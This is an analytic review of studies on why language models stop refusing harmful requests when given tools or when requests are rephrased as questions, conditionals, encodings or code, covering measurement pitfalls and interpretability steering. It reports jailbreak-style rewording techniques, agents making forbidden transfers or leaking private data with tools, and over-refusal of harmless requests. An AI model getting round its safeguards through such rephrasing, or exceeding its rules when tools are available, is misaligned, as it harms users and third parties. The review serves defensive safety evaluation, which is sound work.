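A program that checks only for tool calls can miss harmful answers written as text. In Nawal and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B called the web tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but gave a harmful answer without calling it for another 59.5%. If the program used by Rodríguez and colleagues counted such replies as refusals, it overstated how often the models with tools refused, and the true drop in refusals is larger than reported.

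The scoring in chat could exaggerate the drop instead. AgentHarm's tasks are written for models that can act, so a model without tools may decline because it can't send an email or post a message. Rodríguez and colleagues didn't count a reply as a refusal if the only reason given was a missing ability, but they did count refusals that gave no reason. By this measure, the models also refused 23% to 61% of harmless tasks in plain chat, so some of their refusals of harmful tasks probably had little to do with harm either.

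A lack of tools in chat could explain more of the drop in refusals for some models than for others. Llama-3.1-8B cited harm in only 29% of its chat replies to harmful tasks and refused without giving a reason in another 65%. Counting only the refusals that cite harm would shrink its drop from 84.5 points (94.1% to 9.6%) to 19.4 points (29.0% to 9.6%). That count is too strict, because Llama often refuses harmful requests without explaining why, so the true drop is probably in between. Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and the two Gemma models cited harm in more than 93% of their replies, so a lack of tools can't explain why they refused 15 to 43 points less often when told to make a call.

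The judge was another source of error. On 40 replies per model, a second judge agreed with the first between 67.5% and 95% of the time, with the lowest agreement on Ministral.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared written answers in both settings, all scored by the same judge, and found a much smaller effect. It gave 11 models harmful questions about images, with and without tools for inspecting the image. On average, the models failed to refuse 5.7 percentage points more often with tools. The rate of failing to refuse rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

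The result shows that tools can weaken refusals of requests for plain text. It doesn't show that the larger drops come from scoring, because these tools could only examine pictures and couldn't carry out anything harmful. What the tools returned seemed to matter little, since a fake zoom tool that always returned the original image led to almost the same failure rate as a real one. Failures became more common as the model made more calls, and repeating the original request just before the final answer made refusals more likely. Takehi and colleagues infer that a series of tool results can bury the harmful request.

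### Whether the action is the same request

An explanation and an action also differ in content. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models a rule against transferring more than $1,000 at a time. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rule. With a transfer tool, it attempted or completed forbidden transfers in up to 85% of cases, depending on the type of scenario. But a model without the tool can't transfer money, so it could not have broken the rule by acting. The study also had no condition in which the model could see the tool but had to answer in prose. Rodríguez and colleagues later added one.

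In most cases, this difference in content should make models more cautious with tools. Sending a fraudulent email does more harm than describing one, so a model that judged requests by their content should refuse the action at least as often as the description, but the models refused the action less often.

A single call might do very little, however, since the first step of a harmful plan could be an ordinary hotel search. Rodríguez and colleagues scored only the first reply in their main tests, but they also let the agents work through the tasks over several turns. The two refusal rates differed by an average of 6.3 points, and neither was consistently higher. Llama-3.1-8B was the main exception, refusing 7.5% of tasks in the first reply but 31.6% over the longer runs. Most of the calls were more than harmless first steps, since in runs with a harmful call, models went on to meet an average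 of 46% to 89% of the criteria for completing the task, depending on the model.

Tool operations can also make harmful content harder to see. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* reports that models often complied with requests for fraud and discrimination framed as tool operations, but still refused most requests for hate speech. Fraud can be split into steps that each look routine, but hateful text is still recognizable in any field of a tool call.

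A model may also take the presence of a tool as a sign that the user has permission to use it. Cartagena and Teixeira sorted the models' unsafe runs with a rough keyword search and found that Claude had noted the risk before proceeding in 222 of 254 runs. In one run, it recognised the harm but reasoned that the tools' own access controls would stop anything improper.

A smaller experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues makes it less likely that assumed permission explains the whole drop. They asked models to send someone's private information to an unauthorised person, which the standing instructions explicitly forbade. These instructions were the same in chat and with tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the requests in chat and 0.4% with tools. Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate fell only from 56.4% to 48.4%, and gpt-oss-20b's did not change significantly.

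In the chat version, the model still couldn't send anything, and the two versions were still scored differently. A closer comparison would give the model the same tools in both versions and change only where it puts the harmful text. For example, the bakery's assistant could write the recipe in its reply to the customer or in the text field of a messaging tool addressed to the same customer. The same judge could then score both texts.

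## Commands, questions and sentence templates

Changing the grammar of a request comes closer to changing only its form than giving the model tools does, because tools also change what the model can do. A customer who writes "Explain how to bake the lemon cake" and one who asks "How is the lemon cake baked?" both want the recipe, and the bakery's assistant should treat them alike.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of direct harmful requests, but to 57% on the first try when the requests were reworded as questions about the past. The rewording changed both the sentence type, from command to question, and the tense, from present to past. Klerings and colleagues tested these changes separately and added several other forms. They then looked inside a model for the cause and retrained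 another model to test where the problem comes from.

### One request in eight grammatical forms

The study used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, all originally written as commands. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each request in seven other forms. The researchers tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly from 2024 and 2025. In every model, the attack success rate (ASR) rose most when the command became a conditional. The rise ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu-3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B. The larger model had the larger rise in three of the eight families, so size did not reliably protect against the effect.

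These figures count a request as a success if at least one of ten replies is harmful. If each reply has the same independent chance p of being harmful, then

ASR over ten tries = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Over ten tries, a 1% chance per reply gives an ASR of about 10%, and a 10% chance gives about 65%, so a nine-point difference between single replies becomes a 55-point difference. Ten tries is a sensible measure of what a persistent person could get out of a model, but it overstates how often a single reply goes wrong. For Gemma-2 2B, the small model that Klerings and colleagues used for their internal experiments, the rise in ASR was 60 points when measured over ten tries and 24 points when the model gave only its most probable reply.

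The next table shows those single replies. The harm gap is again the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

| Form | Harmless illustration | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Explain how to bake the cake. | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Statement | I would like to know how to bake the cake. | 2 | 30 | 68 |
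| Present question | How do people bake the cake? | 11 | 16 | 73 |
| Past question | How did people bake the cake? | 17 | 17 | 66 |
| Future question | How will people bake the cake? | 12 | 16 | 72 |
| Passive question | How is the cake baked? | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Noun phrase | An account of the baking of the cake | 21 | 13 | 66 |
| Conditional | If someone wanted to bake the cake, how would they do it? | 24 | 8 | 68 |

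Gemma gave harmful answers more often when a command was rephrased as a question, and more often still when the question was in the past tense. But it also refused fewer harmless requests in these forms, so the harm gap changed much less than the ASR. This looks more like a higher refusal threshold than a failure to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The passive question is an exception, because Gemma answered fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones in that form than in the present-tense question.

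Statements contain no command, yet Gemma gave harmful answers to only two of them and refused more harmless requests in this form than in any other, so the presence of a command doesn't fully explain its refusals. Commands and statements both make it plain that the user wants the thing done, but a conditional about "someone" doesn't. If apparent intent counts as content, rewriting a command or statement as such a conditional changes its content as well as its form. In Zhou and colleagues' checks, indirect or hypothetical rewrites were the most likely to change a request's intent. Klerings and colleagues checked samples of their rewrites for correct grammar, but they don't report a similar test of intent.

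Some answers may also be less useful in the new forms. For example, turning a command to write a deceptive email into a question about how people write such emails changes the request from an email to an explanation. The judge, a model called WildGuard, counted a reply only if it complied and was harmful, which should exclude most bland background. It agreed with human labels on 91.7% of 120 replies, and in nine of the ten disagreements it had labeled a compliant reply a refusal. Judging errors are therefore more likely to have lowered the reported ASR than raised it.

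### Tests in which questions made little difference

Other studies have found that models comply with unsafe questions about as often as with unsafe commands. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote 440 unsafe commands as questions and tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. Six complied less often with the questions. The changes in compliance ranged from a fall of 13 points for Mistral-7B to a rise of two points for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B.

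Part of the explanation is probably how often the models complied before the requests were rewritten. The models in that test complied with 16% to 68% of the commands, so a rewrite could raise or lower the rate. Gemma-2 2B refused every harmful command in the single-reply test, so any effect of rewriting had to be an increase. Xie and colleagues also sampled one reply per request instead of ten, and they didn't test conditionals, which had the largest effect in the later study.

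This kind of change has little effect on recent commercial models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the same requests in six writing styles, including questions, slang and misspellings. Compared with the original commands, average compliance rose from 17.0% to 19.3% for GPT-5.5, from 18.2% to 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 23.2% to 23.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Questions alone could have a larger effect than these averages show, and the averages come from only one reply per request.

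Replacing a command with a question can also make refusal much more likely if the question asks for something else. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, a 2026 study of eight models, turned requests to carry out an act of misconduct into questions about whether the act was acceptable, and refusals rose from 52% to 88%. This changes the content of the request, because the user now wants a judgment instead of help. The effect of asking a question therefore depends heavily on which question replaces the command.

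### A harm signal that stays about the same

Klerings and colleagues next checked whether the models still detected harm in the new forms. They built a probe from 70% of the commands and tested it on the other 30% in all eight forms. The probe compared each prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless commands. It was about 70% accurate in every form, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models still recognise harm when the grammar changes, so some other signal must be causing them not to refuse.

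The probe's steady accuracy supports this, but that accuracy was only 70%. Gemma itself sorted 87.5% of the commands correctly, refusing all 100 harmful ones and answering 75 of the 100 harmless ones. The probe therefore captures only part of the information that goes into a refusal, and a change of form could weaken the rest without affecting the probe. The test set was also small, with about 60 requests in each form.

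An average over all requests can also miss a problem with a few. Gemma answered 24 of the 100 harmful conditionals. If the harm signal had faded in just those 24, the probe's overall accuracy might have dropped by only a few points. A more direct test would compare the probe's harm readings for those 24 requests with its readings for the same requests phrased as commands.

### Sparse autoencoders

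To find the other signal, the researchers needed a way to break a model's activations into parts. A difference in means yields one direction for a contrast that someone has already chosen, such as harmful against harmless. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from the activations themselves, without anyone saying what they should represent. It is a small separate network with two steps:

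f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations for one token. The first step turns it into f, a much longer list of strengths, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second step uses f to rebuild the original activations as closely as possible, and x̂ is the result. Each column of W_dec is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and the matching number in f gives that feature's strength. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for each feature in use:

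‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in f)

The penalty makes the features informative. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the network has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild (3, 4) from three units of the first direction and four of the second, or from five units of the third alone. The penalty favours the second option. If (3, 4) is typical of recipes, the third direction works as a recipe feature. When only a few features are active at a time, many features respond to a recognisable kind of text.

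Another language model writes a short label for each feature after reading examples of text that activates it. Klerings and colleagues treat these labels as rough summaries, and not every feature has a clear meaning. Researchers had already applied the technique to refusal. For example, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) identified features that affect refusal in two open chat models.

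### The imperative feature

Klerings and colleagues adapted a search method from Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. The method starts with the refusal signal R, which is the reading along the refusal direction just before the reply. It then computes the gradient of R at an earlier layer, a list of how much R would change if each activation there rose slightly. The score of a feature with direction d is

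score = d · ∇R

With a gradient of (2, 1), the recipe feature above would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so adding one unit of it would raise R by about 2.

The researchers calculated the scores on harmful conditionals that Gemma-2 2B had answered, because a small intervention might be enough to make the model refuse them. They kept only features whose strength differed between commands and conditionals in a separate collection of ordinary text. They then hand-picked high-scoring features in the first five layers with labels about grammar or phrasing. The feature with the strongest effect was in layer 5 and had a label about imperative verbs and commands.

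They then steered the model by adding this feature to every token of the prompt, at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength. Gemma had given harmful answers to 97 of the 700 requests in the seven forms other than commands. With the feature strengthened, it refused all 97. Three randomly chosen features turned an average of 18% of the harmful answers into refusals. The imperative feature also made Gemma refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on the form.

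Weakening the feature had a much smaller effect. Only 8 of the 100 harmful commands that Gemma had refused now got a harmful answer. Gemma stopped refusing in 23% of cases if harmless replies are also counted, such as an essay that argued against the view it was supposed to promote.

The experiment is good evidence that the feature can cause refusals. The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, though, because the researchers chose the feature and the steering strength, but not the random features, for their effect on the refusal signal. A feature with the same score but no connection to grammar would make a fairer comparison. Lee and colleagues had already found some in the same model. On three hand-written harmless prompts, strengthening features about infectious disease, scams or sexual content made Gemma refuse, often for a reason that matched the feature. They describe that work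 as preliminary, but it suggests that many kinds of feature contribute to the refusal signal, not only those related to grammar.

The feature also may not represent grammar. Two other features in Gemma responded to phrases starting with "how to", which are at least as common in questions as in commands. Strengthening these features turned 91% and 96% of the harmful answers into refusals. The researchers repeated the search in two larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the feature they highlight was labeled "instructions" and flipped 97% of harmful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature about getting guidance or instructions flipped 98%. These features may all respond to someone wanting usable instructions. That would make them partly about content, since instructions usually enable more harm than background information does.

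The steering was stronger than anything that happens in ordinary text, and such large changes can have side effects. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that amplifying refusal features lowered a model's performance on a range of ordinary tests. The opposite change had a weaker effect. Weakening the feature in commands produced eight harmful answers, while rewriting the commands as conditionals produced 24. Losing this feature therefore seems to explain only part of the effect of changing the grammar.

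### Whether refusal needs both harm and a command

Klerings and colleagues infer that refusal depends on a combination of harm and command form. They call this a soft AND gate, after the circuit that switches on only when both of its inputs are on. Their evidence is that strengthening the command signal was enough to cause refusals of harmful requests, where the harm signal was already strong, but worked on only about half of the harmless ones. They also found that a command form doesn't cause refusals when there is no hint of harm. When they gave three larger models 60 everyday requests phrased as commands, the models refused at most 1% of them.

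The paper goes further in its conclusion and calls syntax a necessary condition for refusal. Its own figures contradict this, because Gemma refused 603 of the 700 harmful requests that were not commands, while a strict AND gate would have refused none of them.

A simpler rule fits the results just as well. Suppose the model adds a harm reading h to a contribution c from the form and refuses if the total is above a threshold T:

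refuse if h + c > T, which is the same as h > T − c

Let T be 5.5, and let c be 3 for a command and 1 for a question. Strengthening the feature raises the question's c to 5, and weakening it lowers the command's c to 0.

| Request | h | Command | Question | Question, feature strengthened | Command, feature weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very harmful | 6 | Refuses (9) | Refuses (7) | Refuses (11) | Refuses (6) |
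| Mildly harmful | 4 | Refuses (7) | Answers (5) | Refuses (9) | Answers (4) |
| Harmless but sounds harmful | 2 | Answers (5) | Answers (3) | Refuses (7) | Answers (2) |
| Everyday | 0 | Answers (3) | Answers (1) | Answers (5) | Answers (0) |

This rule reproduces the main findings. The model refuses all the harmful commands and most of the harmful questions. Strengthening the feature makes it refuse all the harmful requests and some of the harmless ones, while weakening the feature lets only the milder harmful requests through. In the rule's second form, a command lowers the harm reading needed for a refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools have the opposite effect.

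Under the additive rule, a strong enough command signal would make a model refuse even an everyday request, such as one to explain a lemon cake, while under a true AND gate no amount would. Klerings and colleagues tested everyday requests only without steering, so their results don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for repairs because a stronger harm signal would make up for an unfamiliar form only under the additive rule.

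### Commands in the training data

A natural place to look for the origin of such a cue is the data that turned the models into assistants. Klerings and colleagues classified the last sentence of each English prompt in the published training data of three model families as a command or a question. Commands made up the majority in every dataset:

| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning |
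|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | – |
| Tulu 3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

Between 96% and 97% of the prompts were also in the active voice. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, attack success rates already differed between grammatical forms after supervised fine-tuning. Later training stages widened the gap for some forms and narrowed it for others.

Having more commands than questions in the training data doesn't by itself explain why models refuse commands more readily. Most of the commands in these datasets are harmless and come with answers. Xiao and colleagues found that training on harmless lists made a model more willing to answer harmful requests for lists. By the same logic, training on many answered commands should make a model more willing to obey harmful ones. The safety examples in Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 were also more evenly divided between commands and questions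 than the rest of the data.

Both the share of each form that gets a refusal and the number of refusals in each form could matter. If a dataset has 800 commands and 200 questions, and 10% of each get a refusal, the form gives no clue about whether to refuse. But only 20 of the refusals are for questions, compared with 80 for commands, and a model with so few examples to learn from may fail to refuse harmful questions. Rarer forms such as conditionals might have almost no examples. Klerings and colleagues did not measure how common conditionals and noun phrases were. Their figures show that the data lacks variety, but linking this to refusal requires an experiment.

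### How a sentence template comes to stand for a subject

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), by Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, uses a harmless experiment to show how a model can learn to associate a sentence's structure with a topic. The paper studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech, such as the adverb, verb, noun, verb of "Where is Paris located?" A model that has seen this template mostly in geography questions might also answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?", which has the same structure.

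To control what the models learned, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own template. Every fact about a country, for instance, linked the subject to the country with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". Facts about a person's occupation or a work's genre used different sentence structures but equally vague wording. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these sentences and tested whether the models could complete them. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model, first with the template it had learned for a type of fact and then with a template from another type.

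| Wording | Own template | Borrowed template |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words from training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy as long as the sentence structure stayed the same, but using a template from another subject roughly halved it. The smaller models showed the same pattern. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had associated each structure with a subject, and that this association could override the meaning of the words. However, random words in the right order usually broke the association.

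The design made the association almost unavoidable, because the wording was so vague that the template was the model's only clue to which type of fact to supply. A sentence that says only that Ontario is associated with something could end in "Toronto" or "Canada". At least one of the antonym sentences also keeps its original meaning by accident, because to "lack" a "detachment" from a country is to be associated with it. The experiment shows that a model will use structure to infer the subject when nothing else in the training data identifies it, but it is weaker evidence about data in which the words identify the subject.

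The researchers also tested existing models on ordinary tasks, such as labelling posts as positive or negative. When given templates with synonyms substituted in, OLMo-2-7B was right 85% of the time on templates it had previously handled correctly and 48% of the time on those it had got wrong. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 36%. But sorting templates by the model's own success almost guarantees some difference, because a template that is confusing in one wording is likely to be confusing in another. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't confirm what GPT-4o was trained on.

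They also found that sentence templates from harmless training tasks could make OLMo-2-7B refuse harmful requests less often. For grammar to affect refusal this way, a model would have to learn it as a spurious cue from training examples in which grammatical form and refusal are correlated. Klerings and colleagues tested this by controlling the training examples.

### Retraining with refusals in many forms

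They fine-tuned three versions of the base Llama-3.1-8B model, which has had no assistant training, on a tenth of Tulu 3's first-stage data. Safety examples made up 1% of the mix for the first two versions. The first version's safety examples were all refusals of commands, and the second's were refusals of requests in a mixture of forms. The third version had no safety examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) over ten tries.

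| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Refusals of commands only | Refusals in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

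Training on refusals of commands protected the model against commands and statements but hardly at all against conditionals. When the refused requests took mixed forms instead, the ASR fell from 85% to 8% for conditionals and by at least 28 points for every other form except commands and statements. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by less than three points. Because the two training sets differed only in the grammar of their safety examples, this is the strongest evidence in the study that training data can tie refusal to form.

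The paper describes the improvement as a fall in the worst-case ASR from 85% to 8%, but after the change the worst form was the plain command, at 23%. Someone who always chose the most effective form would therefore have seen their success rate fall from 85% to 23%, which is still a large improvement. For people who don't choose strategically, the result depends on how they usually write. Assuming the other seven forms were equally common, the mixed version would give fewer harmful answers overall only if commands made up less than about 62% of harmful requests.

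Klerings and colleagues suggest that the mixed version failed on commands because it was trained on fewer refused commands and because most of the ordinary training data still consisted of commands with helpful answers. Xiao and colleagues' SafeStyle avoids this imbalance by matching the form of the refusals to the form of the harmless data. Training on all the original refused commands plus the other forms would show whether the new weakness is avoidable, but Klerings and colleagues didn't test that version.

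Even without any safety examples (first column), the model gave harmful answers to 90% of conditionals and 38% of commands, so refusal training can't have caused the whole gap. Training on refused commands widened the gap from 52 to 85 percentage points. Some of the original gap may come from pretraining, or from the rewrites asking for something easier to supply, such as an explanation instead of a finished document.

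The paper reports no over-refusal rates for the retrained models, and earlier work suggests they could have risen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of harmful questions about the past. With 2% refusals in the mix, the ASR for such questions over 20 tries fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. With 5%, the ASR reached zero but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests, and with 30% it refused 61%. Chen and colleagues avoided over-refusal on multiple-choice questions by including harmless questions in the same layout. Neither study of grammar tried the equivalent, pairing each refused question about the past with a harmless one that gets an answer.

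## Code, pseudo-proofs and encodings: how much of the effect is form

A harmful request phrased as a question or a conditional is still in ordinary words. Red teams, who attack models to find their weaknesses, have also rewritten whole requests in other notations. *CodeAttack* (2024) reported that the safety training of models at the time carried over poorly to harmful requests written as code. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) reports that models gave harmful answers at least half the time to some requests written as mathematics or formal proofs.

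Both findings fit Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization. But attackers design their prompts to succeed, and they often change several things at once, so a high attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show that the notation was responsible.

### What would show that form is the cause

To measure the effect of form, the two versions of a request must have the same content, which is difficult to achieve with code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for information about malicious software, but refused matched requests for working programs 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less often. This is a serious weakness because a working program can do more harm than an explanation, but that difference in content also means the gap isn't purely an effect of form. In Xiao and colleagues' control test, which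 kept the harmful intent fixed, asking for code raised the attack success rate by only 3.5 points.

A fair comparison also gives both versions the same number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reran 160 unmodified prompts from an earlier comparison of attacks, in which Llama 2 7B had an ASR of 31% with one reply per prompt. With 50 replies per prompt, at a setting that makes replies more random, the ASR was 83%. The best attack in the earlier comparison had reached 88%, although with a different judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that at an ordinary setting, the same model's ASR on 50 unmodified requests rose from 0% with one reply to 50% with 100. An attack that keeps the best of many replies therefore has to beat unmodified requests given as many replies before any of its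 success can be credited to its notation.

Even when the content and the number of tries are held fixed, a change in refusals could mean either that the model has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or that it has become more or less likely to refuse any request. Telling these apart requires testing harmless requests in the same form.

### Harmless requests in the same encoding

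An encoding rewrites text in other characters or symbols in a way that a reader can reverse. Researchers usually encode only harmful requests and count the refusals, so a model that refuses everything in that encoding gets a perfect score.

Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers that transform requests, including papers on code, mathematics and formal logic. Only one tested a set of harmless requests in its own encodings and reported how often models treated them as unsafe, which was as high as 40% for gpt-oss-20b. Wei and colleagues also included a harmless control in 2023, but it was a single prompt.

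Zhang and colleagues then ran the missing test on four open models from 2024, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Each model saw every request as plain text, as encoded text inside a wrapper, and as plain text inside the same wrapper. The encoding replaced some characters but left the words the same, and the wrapper was a short notice saying that the request was encoded. The table shows how many harmful and harmless requests each model refused.

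| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless | Wrapper only: harmful / harmless | Wrapper and encoding: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

In the encoding, Llama refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. Its harm gap, the difference between the two refusal rates, fell from 83 points in plain text to −1, while Qwen kept a gap of 55 points. If only the encoded harmful requests were counted, the four models would look similar and Llama would look safest.

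Most of Llama's loss happened before any characters changed. The wrapper alone raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10 to 83, although the requests were still in plain English. Tülu also lost most of its gap to the wrapper. The wrapper made almost no difference to Qwen, which lost 25 points when the characters changed. A test of an encoding can therefore turn out to be mainly a test of the sentence that introduces it. (The notice was false in the wrapper-only version, so some refusals may have been reactions to the mismatch. An equally short but true notice would be a useful further control.)

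The developers of Tülu 3 published a copy of the model after each training stage, which let Zhang and colleagues track the gap through training. From the first stage to the last, it rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 in the encoding. Both improved, but encoded requests stayed about 35 points behind. Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99 to 94 over the same stages, a change small enough to be chance, so a test with only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement.

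### Failing to read and failing to judge

A model that can't read an encoded request can't judge whether it is harmful, so Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to decode and restate the requests. All four could do this for 88% to 98% of the requests in the main encoding.

The decoding check mattered more for a second encoding. Mistral couldn't decode any of it and refused all 200 requests, so its harm gap of zero doesn't measure its judgment. The other three models could read everything. Llama refused 59 harmful and 41 harmless requests, Qwen 86 and 9, and Tülu 44 and 6. Llama's gap was 18 points in this encoding and about zero in the first, while Qwen's was 77, close to its plain-text value. How much the gap shrinks depends on both the model and the encoding, and two encodings are too few to support a general rule.

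A model that can decode a text on request may not decode it when deciding whether to answer. It might refuse because it sees strange characters, even though it could have read them. That would also be a failure to judge the content, but it would happen at an earlier step than reading the text and failing to recognise harm in it.

Models also often respond to an encoded request by repeating it. The judge used by Zhang and colleagues counted these echoes as refusals, as instructed. The researchers recalculated each harm gap without the echoes and rejected the result if the gap moved by more than half the width of its 95% confidence interval. Only two of the seven encodings passed both this check and the reading check on more than one model. The judge was also instructed to count irrelevant replies as refusals, so some refusals in the table may be useless answers.

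Other scoring methods make the opposite mistake. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and tested Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B. The ASR was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. They reviewed 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The same kind of empty reply can therefore count as a refusal in one study and as a harmful answer in another.

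### Rewrites that cancel out in the average

Zhou and colleagues avoided most of these reading problems because their four rewrites (a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question) were ordinary prose. The table shows, for each of five models from 2024 and 2025, the percentage of the study's 370 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | At least one of the five forms |
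|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

Of the 20 comparisons between a rewrite and the original wording, one for each rewrite and model, only six showed a statistically significant difference. In five of those, the rewrite led to fewer harmful answers. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 7.6% to 13.5% on the Chinese translations. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell the most, from 18.9% to 6.8% on the indirect questions, though some of those questions had softened the request. The tests could reliably detect only fairly lopsided changes, so they may have missed small effects in some of the other 14 comparisons.

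Every rewrite lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate, but 13% of the requests went from a safe reply to a harmful answer in at least one rewrite. This was the highest share among the five models, which ranged from 5% to 13%. The averages hide much of this movement because different requests failed in different forms, and the changes largely offset one another.

More forms also mean more chances to fail, so the last column could only equal or exceed the others. Resending the original wording produced no new failures, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in wording. But that result doesn't show that the particular rewrites mattered, because any small edit might change the model's response to a request close to the refusal threshold. Sending five copies that differ only in a comma or a space would test this.

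Harmless requests flipped to refusals at similar rates (6% to 18%), although they came from a different collection. Rewriting therefore seems to push borderline requests in both directions rather than mainly weakening safety. A tester who uses only one wording will miss many failures. On average, a single form revealed 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five forms, and three forms revealed 85%.

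### Discriminability and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, gives separate measures of how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and how willing it is to refuse in general. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory treats an observer as reporting a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Here the signal is harm and the report is a refusal. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

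d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discriminability, which is the distance between the average evidence for harmful requests and harmless ones, in units of their spread. The second, the criterion c, measures bias. It is zero when the threshold is midway between the two averages and positive when the model is reluctant to refuse. c is estimated from behaviour alone and plays the same role as the refusal threshold in the tool experiments.

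Suppose that a new form reduces refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 60% and refusals of harmless ones from 10% to 3%:

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | 0 |
| New form | 60% | 3% | 57 points | 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13 | 0.81 |

The ASR could rise by as much as 30 points, mostly because the model becomes more reluctant to refuse rather than because its judgment gets worse. d′ falls only from 2.56 to 2.13, while the criterion moves from 0 to 0.81. With the change in criterion alone, the model would have refused 68% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, compared with 86% and 14% with the change in d′ alone. The harm gap reflects both changes and would have shrunk by 14 points even if d′ had stayed the same.

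Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used these measures on 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They kept the user's requests the same and varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They tested eight types of prompt with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, and each type had vague and more explicit versions.

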